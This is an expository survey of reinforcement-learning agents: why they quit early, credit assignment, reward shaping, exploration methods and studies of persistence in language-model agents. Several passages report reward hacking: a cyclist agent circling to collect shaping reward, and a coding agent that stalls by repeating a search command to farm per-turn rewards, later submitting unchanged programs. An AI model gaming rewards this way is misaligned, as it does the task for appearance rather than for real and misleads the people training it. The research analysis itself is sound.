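Agents also learn to quit early because finishing a plan requires choosing to continue at every step, while quitting takes only one choice. Suppose an untrained agent has a 20% chance of quitting before each step of the same ten-step plan, with no discounting. It reaches the payoff in only 11% of rollouts. If it takes the first step, it loses 1.8 points on average, because it will probably quit before the payoff. If it quits immediately, it loses nothing. Even an algorithm that estimates these values perfectly will therefore train the agent to quit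 immediately, although an agent that always persisted would gain 10 points.

The first step becomes worthwhile only if the agent's chance of quitting at each later step is below about 13%. But the same training favours continuing when eight or fewer steps remain, so the agent may first learn to finish the plan and then learn that it is worth starting, provided it still starts the plan sometimes.

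### Blaming the wrong step

Even when late rewards count in full, the training algorithm has to determine which steps led to them, a problem called credit assignment. In a common method, group relative policy optimization, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the reward for each attempt, or rollout, with the group's average. It then makes every token in an above-average rollout more likely and every token in a below-average one less likely. Zhang (2026) notes in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* that one wrong action at the third turn and the dozens of correct actions after it all receive the same penalty. On one set of software tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per rollout.

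This method misjudges individual steps but can still be right on average. Suppose that reproducing a bug before trying to fix it raises the chance of success from 20% to 40%, and that half of all rollouts include this step. Most rollouts with the step still fail, and the algorithm penalizes the step each time they do. But the average success rate is 30%, so each success counts as +0.7 and each failure as −0.3. The step's average score is therefore $0.4 \times 0.7 - 0.6 \times 0.3 = +0.1$, while the average score for leaving it out is −0.1. Given enough rollouts, the algorithm will learn to keep the step.

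However, a comparison based on only a few rollouts can easily be wrong. In a group of eight, with four rollouts that include the step and four that don't, those with the step succeed more often 60% of the time, less often 15% of the time, and equally often otherwise. It takes about 40 rollouts of each kind for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. If the step raised the success rate only from 29% to 31%, it would take about 4,200 of each. Individual steps in a long task often have small effects. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a review of 1,547 papers, finds that rewards based only on the outcome become less informative as tasks get longer.

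After some unlucky updates, the agent may include the useful step in only one rollout in fifty. Then 85% of groups of eight rollouts will contain no example of the step, and the algorithm will learn nothing about it from those groups. A useless step that is rewarded by chance can become just as hard to unlearn, because almost every rollout will include it, leaving few without it for comparison. Spreading the credit evenly therefore tends to preserve the effects of early luck, good or bad, and doesn't favour quitting by itself.

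The algorithm could instead credit each step only with the results that come right after it. This reduces the noise but introduces an error that more data can't remove. If a refactoring step breaks ten tests and a routine edit later makes them pass again, the algorithm penalizes the refactoring and rewards the edit. An agent trained this way will learn to avoid refactoring, however often it turns out well.

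The choice of step rewards matters most when every rollout in a group fails, because they all get the same final reward. In that case, *TRCA* (2026) uses step-level rewards as the main source of learning. If those rewards only penalised each setback, the rollout that quit soonest would score highest. In the ten-step plan, a rollout that quits at once scores 0 and one that quits after six steps scores −6, although the second came closer to the payoff.

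Several methods try to balance coarse credit against noisy credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes coarse credit for the whole rollout with finer but noisier comparisons between individual steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the completed rollout to re-estimate what each action was worth.

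Sometimes researchers can't tell from the records whether a step helped or hurt. Zhang proves this abstractly, but a coding example can illustrate it. Suppose an agent continues with its plan on half its tasks and switches plans on the other half, depending on something the records leave out, and succeeds on every task. Continuing might have worked on every task, while switching would have failed on the tasks where the agent continued. Or switching might have worked on every task, while continuing would have failed on the tasks where the agent switched. The records would be identical in both cases. To find out which is true, researchers would have to restore the exact situation before the decision and try both actions.

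### Step rewards that leave the best plan unchanged

Step rewards can help an agent learn before it has ever succeeded, but badly chosen ones can make it carry on forever. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) discusses an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres and collected the reward on each lap.

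Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of step reward that avoids such problems. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, the cyclist now loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so a full circle earns nothing extra. In general, the extra rewards lower the long-term value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions and the best policy stay the same.

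Such a reward can safely penalise a temporary setback. If the potential is the number of tests that pass, the agent loses 10 points when a refactoring breaks ten tests and regains them when the tests pass again. An agent that maximises its undiscounted total will be no less willing to refactor. However, the discount factor in the formula must match the agent's. Suppose the agent discounts by 0.95 per step, and the designer rewards it for the undiscounted change in the number of passing tests. If the repair comes 29 steps after the damage, the 10 points the agent regains are worth only 2.3 after discounting, so the reward discourages refactoring.

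Quitting must also leave the agent with the same potential as finishing, usually zero. Suppose 90 of 100 tests pass, and the real reward is 5 points for passing all of them. A refactoring would achieve this 80% of the time and otherwise break every test. It is worth 4 points on average, so the agent should try it. But if the agent also keeps one progress point per passing test at the end, the refactoring brings 10 more points 80% of the time and loses 90 otherwise. The average result is now −6, so the agent will quit at 90 tests. If every ending has a potential of zero, the agent loses the same 90 progress points whether it quits or refactors, and refactoring is again better by 4. The agent should keep partial credit only if a partly finished task is really worth that much.

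The guarantee covers agents that maximise their long-term total. An agent that looks only at the next reward needs a more accurate potential, ideally the continuation value of the best policy. For the undiscounted ten-step plan, this is 10 at the start, 11 after the first step, and so on up to 20. Each step loses 1 point and raises the potential by 1, so continuing earns 0, while quitting loses the whole potential, and even a completely myopic agent would finish the plan.

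Designers rarely know the continuation value, so they guess. A poor guess doesn't change which policy is best, but it can affect whether the agent finds that policy. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding these shaping rewards has the same effect on learning as using the potential for the agent's initial value estimates. If the potential is too low along a good plan, the agent starts by underestimating the plan's value. An agent that avoids actions with low estimates may then never try the plan often enough to correct them.

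Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, which says that only rewards of this form are safe without further knowledge of the task. *Reward Shaping*, a set of notes on the theory, points out that the proof relies on an assumption about how actions can lead from one state to another. Other step rewards may therefore be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would have to check that they don't make quitting or riding in circles more rewarding than finishing.

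## Exploration experiments in reinforcement learning

An agent has to complete a long plan at least once to learn that it pays off. It therefore has to explore, which means trying actions whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them. Suppose an agent chooses left or right at each of twenty steps, and the only reward comes after twenty moves to the right. If it chooses at random, it succeeds with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt scores zero, even one with nineteen correct moves, so the agent can't improve gradually.

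Occasional random moves work even less well. Under ε-greedy, a common method, the agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest and, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. If it prefers left and picks at random on 10% of steps, it moves right on only 5% of them, and moves right twenty times in a row about once in $10^{26}$ attempts. But an agent that tossed a coin at the start and kept going in the chosen direction would reach the reward in half its attempts.

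### Acting on one belief for a whole attempt

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) study a harder version of this problem in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. The agent starts at the top left of an $N \times N$ grid. At each step it moves down one row and either left or right. A chest at the bottom right is equally likely to hold treasure that adds 1 point or a bomb that subtracts 1. The agent loses a total of 0.01 points if it moves right all the way. It has two actions, and in each square it must learn which one moves it right.

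An agent that maximises its expected score on the current attempt never heads for the chest, because the treasure and the bomb cancel out and the journey lowers its score. Valuing information doesn't help if the agent counts only what it will learn from the next step. Once it knows which button is which in the first square, pressing "right" there lowers its score slightly and gives it no new information immediately. Osband and colleagues use the term deep exploration for exploration that also considers how an action positions the agent to learn later.

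Two strategies solve the problem. An optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise, and learns the best policy in at most about $N$ attempts. A second agent draws a belief about the chest at random before each attempt and acts on it until the attempt ends. It believes in the treasure about half the time, so it needs about twice as many attempts. When $N$ is 50, an agent that chose each action at random would need about $10^{15}$ attempts.

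Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, had already tested the random-belief strategy with neural networks. Their agent keeps several estimates of how valuable each action is. Before each attempt it picks one at random and follows it to the end. On a chain of $N$ squares, any agent without deep exploration needs at least $99 + 2^{N-11}$ attempts on average. With 22 squares this is 2,147, more than the 2,000 the experimenters allowed. The new agent's learning time rose only gradually as the chain grew.

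Two comparisons show that this success depended on persistence. One agent had the same network but picked a new estimate at every step, and another followed a majority vote of the estimates. Neither could explore long chains. The agent needed both varied estimates and enough time acting on one of them to test it. The method also worked in a noisy chain, where a move to the right succeeded only half the time.

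The agent can get farther along the chain if just one of its estimates happens to overrate the untried move in the farthest square it has reached. Training then passes this high value back along the chain until that estimate gives the highest value to moving right in every square on the route. No estimate has to do so from the start, which would be as unlikely as twenty lucky guesses.

On 49 Atari video games, the agent reached human performance about 30% faster on average than the same kind of network with ε-greedy, though the two agents' best scores were similar. In Montezuma's Revenge, it found the first key after 20 million frames, while the ε-greedy agent had scored nothing after 200 million. But it failed to learn properly from that success, so finding a reward was not enough. Osband and colleagues point out that small rewards in many Atari games lead towards the best policy, which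 suits ε-greedy. They expect ε-greedy would fail if the agent received a small immediate reward for dying.

### Repeating a random action

In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) tried a simpler way to sustain exploration. When their agent picks a random action, it also picks a random duration and repeats the action for that long. The probability that the action lasts $n$ steps is proportional to $1/n^2$, so about 61% of random actions last one step and 3% last twenty or more. In the twenty-step chain, an agent that begins by exploring would go right for at least twenty steps about once in 64 attempts.

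An agent rarely gets far from its usual path if all its exploratory runs are short, and it hardly ever uses what it has learned if they are all very long. A few long runs among many short ones worked best in tests, and ecologists have described similar patterns in animals searching for food.

Dabney and colleagues added the method to R2D2, then a strong Atari agent, and compared it with other kinds of exploration on 57 games. In the table, human performance counts as 1, and the last column measures how far the agent fell short of humans on average.

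| Agent | Median score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 16.4 | 0.102 |
| With repeated random actions | 17.8 | 0.077 |
| With one estimate followed per attempt | 16.6 | 0.096 |
| With a bonus for unfamiliar states | 11.1 | 0.151 |

The bonus often gave the best results on the games where rewards are hardest to find, but it lowered scores on many others. Repeating random actions improved exploration with little loss elsewhere.

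The agent picks the duration in advance and ignores what happens until it ends, so it may keep running into a wall for thousands of steps. The method also does badly when the same button has different effects in different squares, as in the chest problem. Dabney and colleagues suggest that an agent might stop early when the value of its situation changes unexpectedly, as an animal stops searching when it sees food.

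Hu, Weng and Ban (2024), in *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made persistence depend on experience. Their agent repeats its last action with probability

$$\frac{\alpha}{\max\left(1, \sqrt{N(s)}\right)}$$

where $N(s)$ is roughly how often training has covered states like the current one. They set α to 1, so the agent always repeats its action in a new state, does so half the time after four visits, and does so 10% of the time after a hundred.

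They tested it on simulated robots. When they fixed the number of repetitions at one, two or four, no setting was best on all three tasks. Drawing the durations from Dabney and colleagues' fixed distribution was ineffective on complex tasks, especially walking and running, where the robot keeps touching the ground and needs frequent small corrections. Agents using the novelty rule learned faster. They also did better than agents that reduced repetition on a preset schedule, which suggests that the benefit came partly from adapting to what the agent had already seen. However, these experiments concern repeated motor commands, and an agent can keep to a plan while changing its action at every step.

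### Returning to promising places

The Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall became standard tests of exploration because their rewards are rare or misleading. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier algorithms failed because they could forget how to reach a promising place, or because their own random moves could knock them off course on the way back. If the way back takes 100 steps, each step has a 5% chance of being random, and any random move spoils the route, the agent will get back only about 0.6% of the time.

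Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the best route to each. It picks a place from the archive, restores the game to that point, and explores for 100 steps, with a 95% chance at each step of repeating the previous action. It adds any new places to the archive and chooses again. A second phase then trains an agent to reproduce the best routes even when the game is slightly unpredictable.

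In *Go-Explore* (2019), the first version of the algorithm scored over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous record. The later version averaged 43,791, compared with 4,753 for human players. On Pitfall, the later version averaged 6,954, slightly above the human average, while earlier methods had scored nothing under the same test conditions.

Go-Explore also solved a task in which a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received no reward until it did. Neither a standard learning algorithm nor an agent with a bonus for new states found any reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found a solution for each of the four shelves with about a fiftieth as many frames, and the trained robot succeeded in 99% of trials.

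In the Atari games, Go-Explore leaves each place after only 100 steps. Unlike Dixit's firm, it can return easily, so it loses little by leaving too soon.

*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) addresses another reason why agents stop exploring. A bonus for new states normally fades as they become familiar, so an agent may have no reason to pass through a familiar room, even if unexplored rooms lie beyond it. The paper's agent clears its memory of visited states at the start of each attempt, so every room earns a bonus again, but the bonus soon fades within the attempt. A second, slower measure of novelty raises the bonus for states that are new across all attempts. The network learns 32 policies at once, which range from pursuing only the game's score to exploring heavily.

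On Pitfall, this agent visited an average of 46 rooms per attempt, crossed 14 of them before its first reward, and scored about 8,400 points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the exploratory policy scored higher than the one that pursued only points. Getting beyond the first level requires many actions that bring no immediate reward, some of them irreversible, and the score-seeking policy did not learn to value these actions. But exploring more did not help everywhere. The agent's median score across 57 games was 1,354% of human performance, compared with 1,921% for R2D2.

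A bonus for novelty can also make an agent persist pointlessly when the environment is noisy. Badia and colleagues tested agents in a maze whose walls changed colour at every step. An agent that treated each new pattern as a discovery could collect the bonus for ever by moving back and forth between two squares. To prevent this, they trained a network to infer each action from the images before and after it. The network learned to ignore changes the agent had not caused. With this network, the agent explored each path as far as it could before turning back.

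In 2020 a successor, Agent57, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021). Researchers then adapted Go-Explore to language models. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) describes one version in which a language model chooses the place in the archive that looks most promising.

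Language models don't start by choosing at random, which makes the chain problem easier in some cases. If a model makes the right move 90% of the time at each of twenty steps, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. If its chance of making the right move at one of those steps is instead one in a thousand, it succeeds about once in 7,400 attempts. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning mostly refines what a model already tends to do. It proposes having the model generate varied strategies in words during training, so that the model explores different plans as well as different wordings of the same one.

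### Language models in bandit tasks

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) examined how language models explore. They told Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, to earn as much as possible by pressing coloured buttons. Each button paid random amounts around its own average, and the models had 50 presses.

Even with written reasoning before each choice, the smallest model tried four of the ten buttons on average, and the larger two tried between six and seven. Without written reasoning, all three tried only two or three. The models settled on the best button they had found and tried hardly any new ones after about ten presses. They gave a button that started badly few further chances, as in the hot stove effect. This greediness is futile continuation whenever the model would expect to earn more by trying something else, including what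 it would gain on later presses from what it learned.

The smallest model also had a frequency bias. When its history showed one button pressed many times in a row, it chose that button 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time but remained greedy. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from pretraining, in which models learn to imitate text. An agent with this bias would tend to continue a long series of similar actions simply because the series was long.

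To distinguish failing to identify the best button from failing to press it, the researchers asked the largest model to use the upper confidence bound rule, a standard method that scores each button by its average payment plus a bonus for having few presses. The model correctly identified the highest-scoring button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% (the paper's introduction gives 64%), it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. These two choices differ only when an untried button scores highest, so in most cases the model had correctly identified an untried button as the one to press but didn't press it.

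Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and the resulting rewards helped them explore. After 30,000 training updates, the share of buttons the smallest model tried had risen by 12 percentage points, after an initial fall. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, the model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. After many repetitions, it was still strongly biased toward that button. Adding 1 point during training whenever the model tried a new button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%.

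When Schmied and colleagues made the largest model try every button first, it did almost as well as the upper confidence bound rule. This suggests that the model could choose well once it had the information, and that its main weakness was gathering that information. They acknowledge that they tested only small and medium-sized models, and that 50 presses are too few for their tasks with twenty buttons.

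Training doesn't always encourage exploration. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), both reinforcement learning and imitation of good examples improved models' earnings in bandit tasks, including tasks six times as long as those in training. But the trained models became more short-sighted, because examples of useful exploration were rare compared with examples of choosing a known good option. Measuring only average earnings would not have revealed this.

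*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test of knowing and doing on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model identified the best option on only 13.7% of steps and acted on that knowledge 41.6% of the time. After the model was trained to read research papers, these figures rose to 16.5% and 50.3%. Its main problem was identifying the best option, so the gap between knowing and doing that Schmied and colleagues found may not be the main weakness of every model.

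Stronger models can also commit too early. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model a choice between two options. They almost always started with the one labeled X, and early wins then kept them there, even when both options were equally good. This did no harm in that case, since switching could not have helped. When one option was better, they chose it 95% to 98% of the time with little randomness in their output, which is close to ideal. But they rarely checked the other option again, so they might miss any improvement in it.

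In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models had to delegate 50 tasks in a row, choosing between two other agents each time. In 30 runs per model, they usually settled on one agent within a few rounds and never reconsidered. They often settled on the worse agent, a mistake that a few more trials of the other could have corrected.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but a stronger stated intention to explore did not make their next choices rarer or more novel. The link between intention and choice became positive when the models had a tool that estimated how uncertain each option was. An agent's stated intention to explore is therefore weak evidence that it will.

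*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that models explored much more when rewards were negative than when they were equivalent but positive. If two options give average rewards of −2 and −1 in one task, and 8 and 9 in another, a rational agent should explore equally in both tasks because the difference between the options is the same. The paper attributes the models' behavior to the way training texts usually present rewards. This behavior could lead an agent to abandon a sound plan because its early scores are negative, or to stay with a poor plan because its scores are positive.

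Models also differ in when they choose to explore. *DORA Explorer* (2026) told models to explore only if they were stuck in a loop or uncertain what to do next. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model chose to explore on 70% of steps in a simulated household and 8% in a science game. For a smaller Llama model, the figures were 11% and 9%.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that current models also explore too little in simulated households, science experiments and crafting games, and that training them to explore improves their results. The models tested include GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. More recent models may do better.

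### Persistence during training and within one task

The chain, robot and Atari experiments are about persistence during training, when the agent makes thousands or millions of attempts and persists in order to gather experience. Once trained, it can cross a dozen empty rooms without deciding whether an uncertain plan is worth continuing, because it has already learned what lies at the end. A high score on Pitfall is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would judge a plan it had never tried.

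In these experiments, the designers also decided when each attempt ends. An agent that draws a belief at random can follow a mistaken one only until the attempt ends, so it can ignore every discouraging result without continuing forever. An agent working on a single long task has no such limit unless someone gives it a budget or a time to reconsider.

The bandit tests of language models come closer to this situation because an already trained model has to learn from results within one run. They show that models often commit too soon to an option that looks good. They reveal much less about whether a model will stay with an option that looks bad at first, since each button gives its reward immediately and none requires ten penalized steps first. The finding about negative rewards is the most relevant to setbacks, but even in that test no option requires early losses to reach a later reward.

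### When an agent cannot start again

Failure does little harm in these games because a new game starts after every loss. Badia and colleagues trained their agent on 35 billion frames, more than 18 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

In the chest problem, suppose the agent already knows how to reach the chest. Its first visit loses 0.01 points on average, because the treasure and the bomb cancel out. If it finds treasure, it can earn 0.99 points on every later attempt, so the visit is worthwhile even if only one more attempt remains. If the bomb took away 100 points, the first visit would lose about 49.5 on average, and the agent would need more than 100 later attempts to make up for it. In either case, an agent with only one attempt should not go.

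Much real work can't be retried. If an agent ruins the only copy of a company's customer records, what it learns may help other companies, but it can't try again with those records. Software projects are often easier to reverse, as Sumner's and Krieger's were. Saved versions of the files let a coding agent return to an earlier state, roughly as the archive does for Go-Explore, but the agent can't use them to unsend an email or recover a spent budget.

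Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version of Go-Explore that returns to promising places by playing the game instead of restoring a saved state. With extra information about rooms and positions, it scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, well above human averages. The method therefore doesn't need to restore saved states, although this version still restarted the game after every failure.

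Hu and colleagues' agent persists most in the states least familiar to it. This is sensible in a simulator, where a fall only ends the attempt, but it could be dangerous for a real robot or an agent with access to live data. Osband and colleagues suggest that an agent could use disagreement among its value estimates to identify actions it doesn't understand. In their Atari games, the estimates agreed at the crucial moments and differed mostly where the choice mattered less. Disagreement would work as a warning only if it also appeared before unfamiliar, irreversible actions, which the Atari games did not test.

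## Training experiments with language-model agents

Testing whether training teaches an agent to quit early requires changing one feature of the reward and then counting how often the agent stops too soon. Few experiments do both. Most report only how many tasks the agent solves, which can change for many other reasons. The most detailed record of stopping comes from models that search images.

### Giving up in visual search

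In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models about small details in large, cluttered images, such as the colour of one person's shoes. A model sees the whole image at limited resolution and can zoom in on one region per turn, up to ten times, before it answers. If a zoom doesn't reveal the target, the model must either look elsewhere or answer with what it has.

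Another language model sorted the wrong answers that two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma4-E4B, gave before any further training. In some, the model gave up, saying that the target was absent or that it couldn't tell. In others, it answered too soon, giving a confident wrong answer after a single zoom. Together, these two kinds of failure made up 75.1% of Qwen's wrong answers and 85.4% of Gemma's. A person checked 50 cases and agreed with 96% of the labels.

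Both models therefore already tended to stop early before the reinforcement learning began. Their developers' earlier training may have taught them to do this, but the study doesn't examine that training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did little to remove the habit. On the hardest test questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 53.8% in the first ten updates but had fallen to 50.0% after 200. The algorithm compared rewards within groups of eight attempts at the same question, so a group with only wrong answers gave no signal about how to find the right one. Early in training, 38% of Qwen's groups and 44% of Gemma's had only wrong answers.

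The reward also favoured quick answers. If a model used $u$ zooms after its first, its efficiency reward was

$$r = -\frac{(1+10u)^{0.15}-1}{1.5}$$

A second zoom lowered this by about 0.29, and using all ten zooms lowered it by about 0.64 in total. Accuracy had more than five times the weight of efficiency. The penalty applied only to correct answers in groups that had at least two, so it encouraged the model to succeed quickly rather than give up.

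Another penalty, for zooms that were tiny or repeated earlier ones, applied whether or not the answer was correct. In a group where every attempt failed, an attempt that stopped after one ordinary zoom avoided this penalty, while one that kept zooming risked it. This resembles the step rewards discussed earlier, which give the highest score to the rollout that quits soonest. Sarch and colleagues did not train a model without either penalty, so the penalties' effect on stopping is unknown.

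### Continuing a failed attempt

The study's own method, Persistent Exploration, checks each answer during training against the correct one. If the answer is wrong, the software deletes it and the reasoning just before it, but keeps the earlier zooms and what they revealed. It then inserts a sentence, written as if by the model, about needing to inspect a different region, and forces another zoom. This repeats until the model answers correctly or runs out of turns. Between 18% and 29% of attempts that first failed eventually succeeded, and the share of groups with no correct answer fell to 23% for Qwen and 26% for Gemma.

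The model learns from the continued attempt as from any other rollout, and also from each answer the software deleted. The algorithm scores the deleted answer against the group's average, which usually results in a penalty, and applies that penalty only to the deleted part. This makes the model less likely to answer at that point, but no less likely to make the zooms that led up to it.

Because nobody can tell the model at test time that its answer is wrong, a third part of the training teaches it to judge whether to accept its answer or retry. If it gives "retry" a probability above one half, the software again deletes the answer and forces a zoom. The trained system's persistence comes partly from the model and partly from the software around it.

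The table gives Qwen's accuracy under different kinds of training.

| Training | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 62.7% |
| Ordinary, with every turn forced at test time | 52.8% | 62.3% |
| Ordinary, ignoring rollouts that ran out of turns | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Some fresh attempts after all eight failed | 59.4% | 68.0% |
| Persistent Exploration | 66.0% | 70.3% |
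| Without the penalty for deleted answers | 65.1% | 67.8% |
| Without the training to judge answers | 64.2% | 66.6% |

On hard questions, accuracy was 16 points higher than with ordinary training, and removing either of the last two parts reduced that gain by less than two points. The continued attempts probably produced most of the gain, although no run removed only them. Learning to judge answers mattered more on easier questions, where a model that can't recognise a correct answer may replace it.

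Extra attempts that started from scratch accounted for 9.4 of the 16 points. Sarch and colleagues attribute the rest to what the model could learn from its failed search. But some of the rest may come from having more chances, because Persistent Exploration continued after every wrong answer, while the method with fresh attempts retried a question only when all eight answers were wrong, and then only half the time.

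Forcing the ordinary model to use all its turns barely helped, so besides stopping early, it also used the extra turns poorly. With limits of two, five and ten zooms, its accuracy over all questions was 63.3%, 63.9% and 62.7%, while the persistent model scored 65.2%, 68.9% and 70.3%.

### More persistence, more repetition

A judge model also read complete attempts at the test questions, both correct and incorrect, and noted how the models searched.

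| Behaviour | No training | Ordinary | Persistent Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops although another zoom could settle a doubt | 29.2% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| Accepts the first plausible view despite a doubt | 8.4% | 16.8% | 1.0% |
| Changes its search after a failure and learns something | 2.5% | 5.1% | 49.1% |
| Returns to the same region for no purpose | 5.1% | 1.9% | 63.2% |
| Repeats a zoom that has already failed | 3.7% | 1.6% | 45.2% |

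Ordinary training made premature stopping slightly less common, even though its reward favoured fewer turns. It also doubled the share of attempts in which the model accepted the first plausible view. Either the penalty on turns or overconfidence could have caused this increase. The persistent model was trained under the same penalties but stopped early far less often, so the penalties don't make early stopping inevitable.

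The last two rows show a drawback of persistence. The persistent model searched more flexibly, but in nearly half its attempts it also repeated a zoom that had already failed. These repeats are futile continuation, though they did little harm here because the model could take only ten zooms. Every question had an answer somewhere in the image, so the model never had to learn that a search was hopeless. Sarch and colleagues suggest more selective persistence as a next step.

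### Paying an agent to keep busy

In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that rewards for individual steps can make an agent keep working for too long. They trained a small model (3 billion parameters) to repair software in at most 15 turns. The agent was supposed to end each task by submitting its changes. The final reward was 10 if the changes passed the tests, 0 if they failed, −1 if the agent submitted without changing anything and −2 if it never submitted. The agent could also earn up to 0.4 per turn for writing a command in the right format, getting it to run and choosing a suitable tool.

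When Sun and colleagues added these rewards together, the total rose throughout training while the final reward fell. The share of tasks in which the agent submitted anything dropped from 47.6% to 1.4% after 100 updates. The agent had learned to repeat the same text-search command until it ran out of turns.

Stalling was attractive because an agent that stalls for 15 turns can score $15 \times 0.4 - 2 = 4$, while one that submits a failed repair after five turns scores at most 2. Only a successful repair scores much more, and the model managed that on about one task in 500. Stalling and then submitting on the last turn would have scored 5, or 6 if the model had also made some change to the program, but it learned only to stall.

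These rewards were myopic because they credited each command whether or not it helped repair the program, yet they led the agent to keep going rather than quit early. Whether such rewards encourage an agent to continue or quit depends on whether an ordinary step gains or loses points.

Sun and colleagues added a gate that cancels the step rewards if the agent submits nothing or submits an unchanged program, so stalling earns −2. With the gate, the agent submitted on 93.8% of tasks after 75 updates, but it had changed the program on only 22.4%, so about three quarters of its submissions were unchanged programs. The final reward encouraged this in an agent that could rarely repair anything, because submitting an unchanged program scored −1 and submitting nothing scored −2. The gate stopped the stalling, but the agent often learned to give up instead, and the share of tasks it solved stayed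 at 0.2%.

The step rewards still helped when they were limited. Submissions and changes increased more slowly when the gate cancelled these rewards for every task the agent failed to solve than when the agent only had to submit something to keep them. Without a gate, submissions and changes eventually fell to zero.

### Training on longer tasks in stages

Researchers can start training with tasks short enough for the model to finish, instead of rewarding individual steps. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school mathematics questions into long problems, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. The model earned a reward only for the final answer. It trained first on single questions, then on chains of two, and so on up to five.

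Before training, the model solved 3.6% of five-question chains. Training only on five-question chains reduced this to 1.5%, and training on a random mixture of lengths reduced it to zero. The staged approach raised it to 9.8% with the same amount of computation.

The problem that held back visual search probably explains this result too. If every five-question chain were equally hard, a model that solves 3.6% of them would fail all eight attempts in 75% of groups. After training on chains of up to four questions, the model solved 9.2% of the five-question chains, which under the same assumption would reduce the share of groups with no successes to 46%. Training on shorter chains gave the model enough skill to solve some of the longer ones, and it could then learn from those successes.

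Motwani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length if training uses only full-length chains. If training instead moves through progressively longer chains, the number grows only in proportion to the length, about as it would with a reward for every correct step. The proof assumes that the model masters each length before moving to the next. In the experiment, the model solved only 18% of four-question chains when training moved on to five-question chains, so the proof explains why training in stages helped better than it explains how much it helped. The experiment also doesn't directly test quitting, because the model writes one continuous solution and never has to choose between plans.

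*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used staged training for an agent that does face such choices. The agent had to reproduce the results of a research paper, which can take about 12 hours. It first learned to imitate a stronger model's long recorded attempts, which were cut into overlapping pieces. This raised its average number of turns from 115 to 733 and its score from 38.6 to 55.9. It then trained by reinforcement learning with time limits of two, four and six hours, after which it scored 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6, respectively.

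Most of the improvement and the large increase in turns thus came from imitation, before reinforcement learning began. Each longer time limit also came with more training, and Liu and colleagues did not compare their schedule with the same amount of training at a six-hour limit throughout, so the extra training alone may explain some of the later gains. The software around the agent also blocked the command for ending a task early in each attempt, so the number of turns is a poor measure of the agent's willingness to continue.

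KLong's agent could earn some reward for an unfinished attempt, which probably helped. When time ran out, a judge model scored whatever code the agent had written. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), an agent that reaches its turn limit without finishing receives zero, so a plan that needs more turns than the limit allows earns the same reward as doing nothing.

*AgentGym-RL* (2025) also limits agents to a few turns at first and raises the limit in phases. *Elastic Horizon* criticizes such schedules for depending only on how long training has lasted, not on how well the agent is doing. If the limit rises too slowly, an agent may spend much of its training learning to avoid plans it could soon have finished.

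### Learning that stops too soon

Premature convergence means that training stops improving before it has to, not that an agent quits a task early. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by giving each mathematics question a fixed total reward, split among its correct answers. If one answer in eight is correct, it scores 0.88 above the group's average. If seven are correct, each scores only 0.02 above it. The model therefore learns most from rare successes and little from questions it usually answers correctly.

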